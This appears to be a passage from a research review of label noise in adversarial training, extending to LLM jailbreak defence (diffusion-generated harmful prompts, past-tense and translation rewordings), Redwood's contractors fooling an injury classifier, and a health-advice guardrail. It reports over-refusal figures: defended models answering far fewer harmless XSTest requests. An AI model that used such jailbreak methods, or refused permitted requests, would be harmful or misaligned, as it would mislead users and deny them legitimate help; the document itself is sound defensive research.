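Wrong labels do more harm once a network memorises them. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks that fitted wrong training labels became much easier to attack, while their ordinary test error rose far more slowly. A memorised error can create a small region that the network assigns to the wrong class. Few test images fall inside the region, but an attacker can push many nearby images into it. Stopping training early reduced the damage. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise found that test accuracy peaked before networks had fitted the wrong labels, and that PGD training failed altogether when 80% of the labels were wrong.

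Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this explains robust overfitting, the late fall in test robustness, even when every original label is correct. They count more as an error than a horse that has visibly turned into a dog. If an attack reduces the probability that an image shows a horse from 100% to 90%, the inherited label still treats the horse as certain. Across many such images, about 10% of the labels are then effectively wrong. They prove that the share of wrong labels is at least

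$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

minus a term that shrinks with more data. Here q is the average probability that an original image belongs to its labelled class, L limits how steeply that probability changes, and σ_m and σ_M are limits on its curvature. According to the first term, there should be more label noise with larger attacks and with more ambiguous images. But if the original images are perfectly clear (q = 1), or if ε is large, the bound can be zero or negative and guarantees nothing.

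Their experiments are more convincing than the bound. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with ε = 16/255, and then trained an ordinary network on this fixed set, keeping the original images' labels. Its test error fell and then rose. The error did not rise this way when they trained on the original images or on images with random noise of size 80/255, which made the task about as hard but was not aimed at changing the class. Robust overfitting also weakened when they reduced ε or kept only images that several networks classified confidently.

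After about 1,000 epochs of adversarial training, the robust test error of a large network began to fall again. In ordinary training, this second fall often requires a substantial share of wrong labels, so it may be another sign that some synthetic points are mislabeled.

Other explanations are still possible. Attacks differ from random noise in their effect on the true class, but they also contain regular patterns that a network could memorise. Wang and colleagues also eliminated robust overfitting by adding generated images, although attacks on those images should distort their classes just as much. This result still fits Dong and colleagues' account if the harm comes from memorising wrong labels, since a network that sees each of many millions of images only a few times has little chance to memorise them.

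### A million points with 5% wrong labels

Suppose a training set has 50,000 correctly labeled real images and a million synthetic ones, 5% of them with wrong labels. That makes 50,000 wrong labels, as many as there are real images. Training for 400 epochs in batches of 1,024 uses 20 million images, counting repeats.

One option is to draw real images more often. If they make up a share α of each batch, the share of wrong labels is 5% × (1 − α). Another is to discard the 200,000 synthetic images with the least confident labels. If 60% of the wrong labels are among them, this removes 30,000 wrong labels and 170,000 correct ones, leaving 20,000 errors among 800,000 images, or 2.5%.

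| Training set | Wrong labels in the set | Wrong labels per batch | Uses of each synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images drawn equally often | 50,000 | 49 | 19 |
| 30% real images per batch | 50,000 | 36 | 14 |
| 80% real images per batch | 50,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Filtered, 30% real images per batch | 20,000 | 18 | 17.5 |

Weighting makes each wrong label appear less often, which should make it harder to memorise, but it doesn't correct any labels. It also makes the network train on each real image more often, 320 times when α is 80% compared with 120 times when α is 30%, which gives it more opportunity to overfit to them.

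The filter halves the error rate only because the classifier's confidence was a good predictor of which labels were wrong. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a whole type of image, and only 20% of the errors are among the discarded images, the error rate stays at 5%.

Filtering can also remove the images researchers wanted most. Suppose 100,000 of the million images lie in sparse regions, and the classifier is so unsure of these that the filter discards 70% of them. Their share of the synthetic data drops from 10% to less than 4%.

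### The evidence for filtering

To test filtering, Uesato and colleagues ranked photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images by a classifier's confidence and added the top 100,000, 200,000 or 500,000 to the training data. Robust accuracy was 52.6%, 53.4% and 49.0%, compared with 52.6% for the best earlier method, which used no extra photographs. Clean accuracy also fell from about 86% to 78% with the largest set. They blame the lower-ranked photographs, many of which showed none of the ten classes. The number of photographs alone can't be the problem, because Carmon and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, succeeded with 500,000 chosen by a separate data-selection classifier.

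The case for filtering is weaker with good generators, which rarely produce images outside the requested classes. Gowal and colleagues filtered the images from BigGAN and VDVAE, keeping the best-scoring million out of five million. They didn't filter the images from DDPM, which gave the best results. Ouyang and colleagues' selection rules made a large difference with 50,000 generated images and almost none with a million.

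There seems to be no published count of how many sparse-region images a confidence filter discards. The share is probably large, because Sehwag and colleagues' results suggest that classifiers may have poor features for unusual images.

A less strict rule might keep some of them. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, two networks label each image, and the image is dropped only if they disagree and both are less than 90% confident. An image of an unusual truck stays in the training set if both networks label it a truck, even with low confidence. The rule won't catch errors that both networks make, which are likely if they were trained on the same photographs.

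### Soft labels

A soft label spreads probability over several classes. Dong and colleagues first train a network adversarially in the usual way, then use its predictions to label attacked images for a second network. For example, if the first network gives an attacked image of a horse 60% for "horse" and 40% for "dog", a weight of 0.8 on this prediction and 0.2 on the inherited label "horse" makes the new label 68% horse and 32% dog. They choose the weight, and a setting that controls how confident the predictions are, by checking which values give the best predictions of the labels of attacked validation images.

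The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Inherited labels, best and final | Soft labels, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35%, 41.42% | 49.05%, 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79%, 19.75% | 26.36%, 26.24% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.20%, 15.40% | 18.29%, 18.39% |

Soft labels almost eliminated robust overfitting on all three datasets. The gain at the best point in training was only one or two percentage points, so early stopping provides much of the same benefit. The improvement doesn't prove that the inherited labels were wrong, since less confident labels can reduce overfitting for other reasons.

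Najafi and colleagues recommend soft labels for unlabelled data too, because hard pseudo-labels can lock in a model's early mistakes. Their method resisted attacks better than ordinary pseudo-labelling on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. But ordinary pseudo-labelling was used without adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft labels.

Soft labels are the best-supported remedy for classes that attacks have blurred. They help much less when the labelling network is confidently wrong.

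### A different radius for each image

If an attack of size 8/255 can make one image of a horse look like a dog but leaves another clearly a horse, the first image needs a smaller radius. The ideal limit for an image x is Tramèr and colleagues' ε*(x), but they use it only as a definition. They also prove that building a distance measure that always agrees with people about which images belong together is as hard as solving the classification task.

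The closest thing to a test is Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's training with Voronoi cells, which brought no average gain on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that a radius based on distances between existing images would often be too large. On CIFAR-10, half the distance to the nearest image of another class is always at least 27/255, and changes of 25/255 can already fool people.

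### Points without a class

A synthetic point doesn't need a label if training only asks the network to give a steady answer around it. Uesato and colleagues tested this by minimising the smoothness loss on unlabelled images:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

Here D measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the original image x and its attacked version x′. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, this method raised robust accuracy by 12.9 points over the best method that used only the labelled images. Pseudo-labels did better on CIFAR-10 and about equally well on SVHN. Combining the two approaches gave 54.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 55.5% from the same images with correct labels.

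A smoothness loss is a good option when the pseudo-labels are unreliable, and it suits sparse regions because it doesn't need a confident classifier. But it can't fix a radius that is too large. If the attack turns a horse into a dog, the loss still penalizes the network for changing its prediction.

Some images should be labelled "none of these". About 440 of the 727 invalid images in the human study showed no clear object, and Paknezhad and colleagues' noise points show no object at all. Tramèr and colleagues include such a class in their definitions, but neither they nor the other researchers covered here train a network with it. Adding the class would also give attackers a new target, since they could make a network wrongly output "none of these" for a recognisable horse.

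### Human checking

So far, researchers have mostly checked test images for wrong labels. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images from the test set, their network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate of human accuracy rose from 90.46% to 96.46%. They suggest removing invalid images during training too, but haven't tested this.

One person checking a million generated images at five seconds each would need about 1,400 hours, which is expensive but possible. The check would catch bad generated images and wrong pseudo-labels. It would miss cases where an attack later changes an image's true class, because adversarial training makes a new altered copy each time it uses an image, for a total of 20 million copies in the 400-epoch example.

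Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every label. If 50 of 1,000 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between about 4% and 6%. A second sample, drawn only from sparse regions, would show whether labels there are wrong more often, a difference that could easily be missed in the overall rate.

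## Experiments with synthetic prompts for language models

Researchers can set an exact limit on how much an attacker may change an image, and changes within that limit usually leave the correct label the same. Text has no agreed measure of distance between two texts and often has no class label. Researchers who train language models to resist attacks therefore generate varied prompts (the texts that users send to a model) and judge the model's answers instead of checking a predicted class.

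### What replaces the sphere and the label

The number of words that differ between two prompts is a poor guide to whether they call for the same answer. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence into Finnish changes every word but keeps the meaning. If the distance between prompts were measured by counting changed words, no covering sphere would have trustworthy labels.

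Language models turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and distances between embeddings are easy to compute. But most points in this space match no token, so a ball around a prompt's embeddings consists almost entirely of inputs that nobody could type. Training on these inputs can still be useful.

The label is also different for language models. An image classifier should keep assigning the label "panda" when the pixels change. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, a team at the Technical University of Munich describes the requirement for a language model as not producing harmful content, whatever the prompt. The prompt matters only as a trigger, so its meaning can change. Each training example pairs a prompt with a harmful response to avoid and a refusal to give instead.

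This avoids labels that were right for the original but wrong for the altered copy. However, a generated prompt may turn out to be harmless, and training on it would then teach the model to refuse a reasonable request.

### Ordinary requests that training missed

The Munich team starts from the fact that a model with earlier defences may withstand a long, carefully optimised attack string and then comply when someone rephrases the request in the past tense or in another language. These rewordings are ordinary sentences that were missing from the training set.

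The team separates optimisation error, which occurs when the attack used in training fails to find the worst change near a given prompt, from approximation error, which occurs when the training prompts cover the range of real prompts badly. Earlier methods worked mainly on optimisation error. Although nobody can draw balls around text prompts, approximation error corresponds to the gaps between training balls.

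To reduce it, the team wants pairs of prompts x and responses y from natural language, restricted to harmful responses. If q is the distribution of natural language and h(y) = 1 means that y is harmful, the target is

$$\tilde q(x,y)=q\big(x,y\mid h(y)=1\big).$$

Drawing a pair means picking a harmful response y, then picking a prompt from q(x | y), the distribution of prompts that would naturally come before that response.

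The second step is hard for an ordinary language model because it writes from left to right, from prompt to response. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere, including before existing text. The team fixed the response and had LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, fill in the prompt. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in a standard training collection, tested them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 per behaviour that drew the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600. This filter also removes most of the harmless prompts, which would have had the wrong target.

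The diffusion prompts were more varied than those from two common attack methods. The average cosine similarity between their embeddings was 0.178, the lowest of the three methods (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Diffusion prompts written against one model also worked on five others more often than the other attacks did, which suggests that they exploit something common to language models.

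The Munich team's idea of where data is missing differs from the one behind most of the image experiments. The team looks for prompts that are quite likely in natural language but absent from a small training set, whereas Sehwag and colleagues steered their generator towards unusual images.

### The training objective

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) combines these prompts with an older method, continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the embeddings of each prompt. The objective is to minimise

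$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

where p_diff is the diffusion model's distribution of prompts, δ is the change to the embeddings, θ stands for the weights of the protected model and y_ref is a refusal. The bracket is large when the harmful response is more probable than the refusal. With invented numbers, if an attacked prompt gives the harmful response a probability of 20% and the refusal 5%, the bracket equals ln 4, or about 1.4. If training changes these to 1% and 50%, it drops to about −3.9.

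The last term penalises the model for answering ordinary conversations differently from before. Without something like it, refusing everything would be an excellent solution.

The team set the perturbation radius to infinity and limited the attack only by its number of steps. With images, an unlimited radius would make the labels wrong. Here the desired response is a refusal wherever the embeddings end up, so the label stays correct without a limit on the radius.

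A theorem also covers the case where the loss never exceeds M in size and the diffusion model's prompts differ from natural ones by at most ε on average, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event). In that case, the loss under attack on natural prompts differs from the loss on generated prompts by at most 2Mε. This resembles the Wasserstein bound for generated images and has the same weakness, since nobody can measure ε for natural language. The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions, because their loss is a difference of logarithms, which has no upper limit, and because keeping 16 prompts out of 1,000 gives a distribution quite unlike the diffusion model's own.

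### Robustness and refused requests

The team tested two models on 100 harmful behaviours from another collection, using five kinds of attack. An attack succeeded if a judging model scored the answer above 0.5 for harmfulness. The table gives results for Llama3-8B, with attack success rates in the middle columns. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one of the five attacks worked. The last column comes from XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

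| Training | Optimised strings | Random variations | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

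MixAT, the best earlier method here, combines perturbed embeddings with attacks written in text. DAT cut the share of behaviours that at least one attack could break from 77% to 36% on one model and from 75% to 18% on the other, Qwen2.5-14B.

Both parts of DAT were necessary. Training on diffusion prompts alone did little to stop random variations, and training with perturbation alone did little to stop diffusion prompts. Similarly, Stutz and colleagues found that training on natural variations of images didn't protect against pixel attacks.

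However, nearly all of DAT's improvement over MixAT is against the diffusion attack, which uses the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. The test behaviours came from a different collection, so the training carried over somewhat to new requests. But against the other four attacks, success rates were 0% to 8% for DAT and 1% to 4% for MixAT. The main tests also leave out translation and the past tense, the two failures that motivated the work. A fair test of the distribution gap would use natural rephrasings from a source that DAT never trained on.

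After DAT, both models answered far fewer harmless requests. Llama3-8B answered 46.4% of those in XSTest, down from 66.0%. Continuous adversarial training caused exactly the same drop, so the generated prompts probably weren't the cause on this model. They may have contributed on Qwen2.5-14B, where the figure fell from 74.8% to 54.4% with continuous adversarial training and to 46.4% with DAT. General knowledge declined much less. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 64% for Llama3-8B and fell from 79% to 77% for Qwen2.5-14B.

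Raising the number of different prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of diffusion attacks on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed around 40%. The main model answered more harmless requests (46.4%), which may be why its attack success rate in the table is higher, at 32%. The choice of prompts mattered even more than the number. Using a single prompt per behaviour that was likely to work on an undefended model gave 46% robustness, compared with 39% for 16 prompts that were unlikely to work.

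### Sparse regions in a collection of maths problems

Unlike DAT, *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues, 2026) measures how crowded a region is. However, it aims to improve accuracy on maths problems and doesn't test resistance to attack.

The experiments start with a small "student" model and the collection of about 400,000 maths problems used in its earlier training. The student's embeddings, reduced to two or three dimensions, give each problem a position on a map. A small window slides across this map, and the problems inside it are counted at each step. For one student, most windows held 30 to 50 problems, and about 1,000 held fewer than ten. These last windows are the sparse regions. The procedure skips empty windows, so it fills sparse regions within the data but not the empty space around it.

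For each sparse region, the method picks two problems from opposite sides and averages their embeddings. To turn the average into text, the researchers feed it to the student model with an instruction to copy its input, and the student writes something between the two problems. A larger "teacher" model then uses both originals and this in-between text to write a new problem with an answer. For example, a problem about discounts and one about train speeds might lead to a question about the price of a faster ticket.

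This is interpolation, as with blended photographs, but the teacher cleans up the blend and writes a new label for it, so nobody has to decide what a mix of 50% of one answer and 50% of another would mean. The label will be wrong if the teacher makes an arithmetic mistake.

Jayaraman and colleagues report a strong correlation between the density of a region and the student's accuracy there. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on examples made from random starting problems or from sparse regions.

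| Student | Before | 500 random | 500 sparse | 4,500 random | 4,500 sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B Code | 55.0% | 76.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 35.4% | 62.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% |

The sparse examples outperformed the random ones in every comparison. With 4,500 examples, the gain was around two percentage points. Mistral gained 27 points with 500 sparse examples, but 500 random examples left its performance exactly unchanged, which is odd enough that the run would be worth repeating.

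The random and sparse methods differed in how they made new problems, as well as in where those problems were placed. The random method made each new problem from one starting problem, while the sparse method interpolated between two. Interpolating between pairs from crowded regions would separate the two effects. The map is also a concern because the researchers made it with t-SNE, a flattening method that keeps neighbours together but doesn't preserve density reliably. A thin patch on the map may not be thin in the original space of several thousand dimensions.

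### People who write the attacks

Before researchers had diffusion models to write prompts, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, paid people to do something similar. Its 2022 project addressed how to train a system on its failures when no computer program can recognise a failure. This problem is central to AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview about the work.

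In a deliberately simple task, a language model had to add a fourth sentence to a three-sentence story without anyone getting hurt. A second model, the classifier, rejected any proposed sentence that seemed to describe an injury. The researchers treated an injury as a stand-in for a catastrophe, something that must practically never happen.

The researchers first trained the classifier on ordinary story text with some extra examples of injuries. Contractors then tried to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier failed to flag. These passages didn't have to resemble any earlier example, so they are adversarial in a looser sense than the altered panda. Some contractors worked unaided, while others used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. A program also paraphrased existing passages. People judged whether the passages contained injuries,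 and the researchers added those the classifier had missed to the next round of training.

The researchers set the classifier so cautiously that it rejected more than half of all proposed sentences. This hardly affected the quality of the writing. Raters who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the unfiltered ones about 51% of the time.

With random story openings, the injury rate fell from around 2.5% without a filter to 0.003% with the first classifier. Adversarial training lowered the estimate to 0.002%, but at rates this low, a test set of 100,000 contains only a few failures, so the last drop could be due to chance.

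Finding a failure by random sampling would have required checking about 30,000 sentences and cost roughly $10,000. A contractor using the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. After adversarial training, finding one with the tool took 26 minutes.

The classifier was almost perfect on ordinary text, but a person trying to fool it could still succeed in under half an hour. Later classifiers did improve. They resisted most of the passages written against earlier ones, while earlier classifiers failed on most of those written against later ones, so new training didn't simply bring back old weaknesses. But the project had hoped to make failures nearly impossible to find, and it only doubled the time needed to find one. Redwood later said that its first account had been too positive.

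Several explanations are plausible. The tool-assisted attacks yielded about 4,900 labelled passages, which isn't many for a network of 304 million parameters. A character in a story can also get hurt in thousands of ways, and the classifier had to detect all of them. One of the researchers expected larger models to learn more from each example. Redwood acknowledged that this kind of training can only fix a failure after somebody has found an input that triggers it, a limit that neither more labels nor a larger model would remove.

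### One human label for a whole cluster

Human labels are expensive, so in *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research tried to get more use out of each one. Their guardrail, a small model that checks what a language model writes, detects health advice, meaning any explicit recommendation about what a person should do.

The researchers had human-written examples, but the guardrail would have to process machine-written text. To produce machine-written versions, they asked a language model which question each text might answer, then gave that question back to the model and kept its reply.

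Copying the original label would often have been wrong. When the original texts contained health advice, 54% of the replies still contained advice for one dataset and only 18% for another. Copied labels are far more reliable for images at the usual radius.

An earlier version of the guardrail sorted the replies by predicted class and clustered them by their embeddings. A person labelled only the text at the centre of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster got the same label. With 20 clusters for 2,747 texts, each human label applied to 137 texts on average. Each cluster is effectively a covering sphere in embedding space, with a human-labelled text at its centre.

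Cheng and colleagues checked two random texts from each cluster. The labels were right for 87.5% of them in one dataset, 90% in the second and 100% in the third, where none of the texts were about health. The first figure appears to come from 40 texts, so the true rate could easily be between 74% and 95%. Nearly all the mistakes were texts about health that didn't give advice. These texts lie close to the border between the classes, where a shared label is most likely to be wrong.

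The final detector was trained first on a mixture of real and synthetic text, then on synthetic text alone. Its published scores are consistent with a test set of 402 texts, 241 of which contain health advice. Together, the scores and these totals give the following error counts.

| Detector | Advice missed, of 241 | Wrongly flagged, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real text | 45 (19%) | 30 (19%) |
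| Trained on synthetic text | 57 (24%) | 15 (9%) |
| Trained in two stages | 36 (15%) | 23 (14%) |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 16 (7%) | 58 (36%) |

The two-stage detector had the highest accuracy, 85.3%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, reached 81.6%, a difference of 15 texts. GPT-4o missed less than half as much advice as the detector but raised more than twice as many false alarms, so the better choice depends on which error does more harm.

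A company that blocked every answer flagged by the two-stage detector would wrongly block 14% of the advice-free answers in this test. The rate in everyday use could be much lower, because most conversations have nothing to do with health. IBM has deployed the detector in its internal guardrails.

Training on the real and synthetic text together in one round gave 80.6% accuracy, slightly less than training on either alone. Cheng and colleagues also report that the order of the two training stages matters, but their four scores for the reversed order are identical to those for an unrelated model in the same table, which looks like a copying error.

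### When the label depends on what people value

Health advice and injuries in stories are fairly easy to recognise. Some researchers hope to train AI systems on a much harder judgement, whether an action is good. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why robustness would matter there. Even if a model judges nearly all natural cases correctly, it isn't safe to run a huge search for actions it scores highly, because the search may find strange cases on which the model is wrong.

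Davis recalls a 2018 disagreement about whether training can remove such cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, expected that by the time people tried to build human-level AI, competitive training methods would still leave "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a large enough network with enough data could become robust through adversarial training. Davis thinks later image experiments somewhat favor Christiano's view.

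A commenter under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training needs a limit on what the attacker may do, as well as true labels, and that both would be missing. The commenter argued that a superintelligent search has no obvious limit, and that copying the label of a nearby example, as image researchers do, doesn't work for judging how good a situation is.

Two plans for a medical trial can match in every detail except that one leaves out asking the patients for consent. The plans are close by any ordinary measure of text similarity, but most people would judge them very differently. A larger collection of labelled plans helps only if it happens to include that contrast.

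The obvious alternative is to ask people about each new case. The commenter thought this would be too slow and expensive with current methods, which need many examples, and Redwood's experience supports that. Human judgement may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Davis describes how Gaziv and colleagues used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs. The changes had an L2 size of 30, whereas the photographs typically differ from one another by about 130. These changes altered what people reported seeing when they viewed the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect.

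Most of the replies discussed a separate point about image models' reliance on fine detail, which one reader said shrinks as models grow. Another reply, which bears indirectly on labels, argued that people handle unfamiliar situations by reflecting, experimenting and telling one another what they learned, rather than by perception alone. If that is right, nobody may know the correct label for a new moral case until people have thought about it, and a contractor's quick rating could be a poor substitute for that thinking. The commenter suggested first working out how people make progress on philosophical questions, then using that understanding to correct a model's judgements in unfamiliar cases.

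Despite this objection, synthetic data may still be useful for questions of value, because neighbouring cases will often deserve the same judgement, just as most of the texts in Cheng and colleagues' clusters deserved the same label. But a search for the highest-scoring action would tend to find the exceptions, so a low average error rate is little reassurance.
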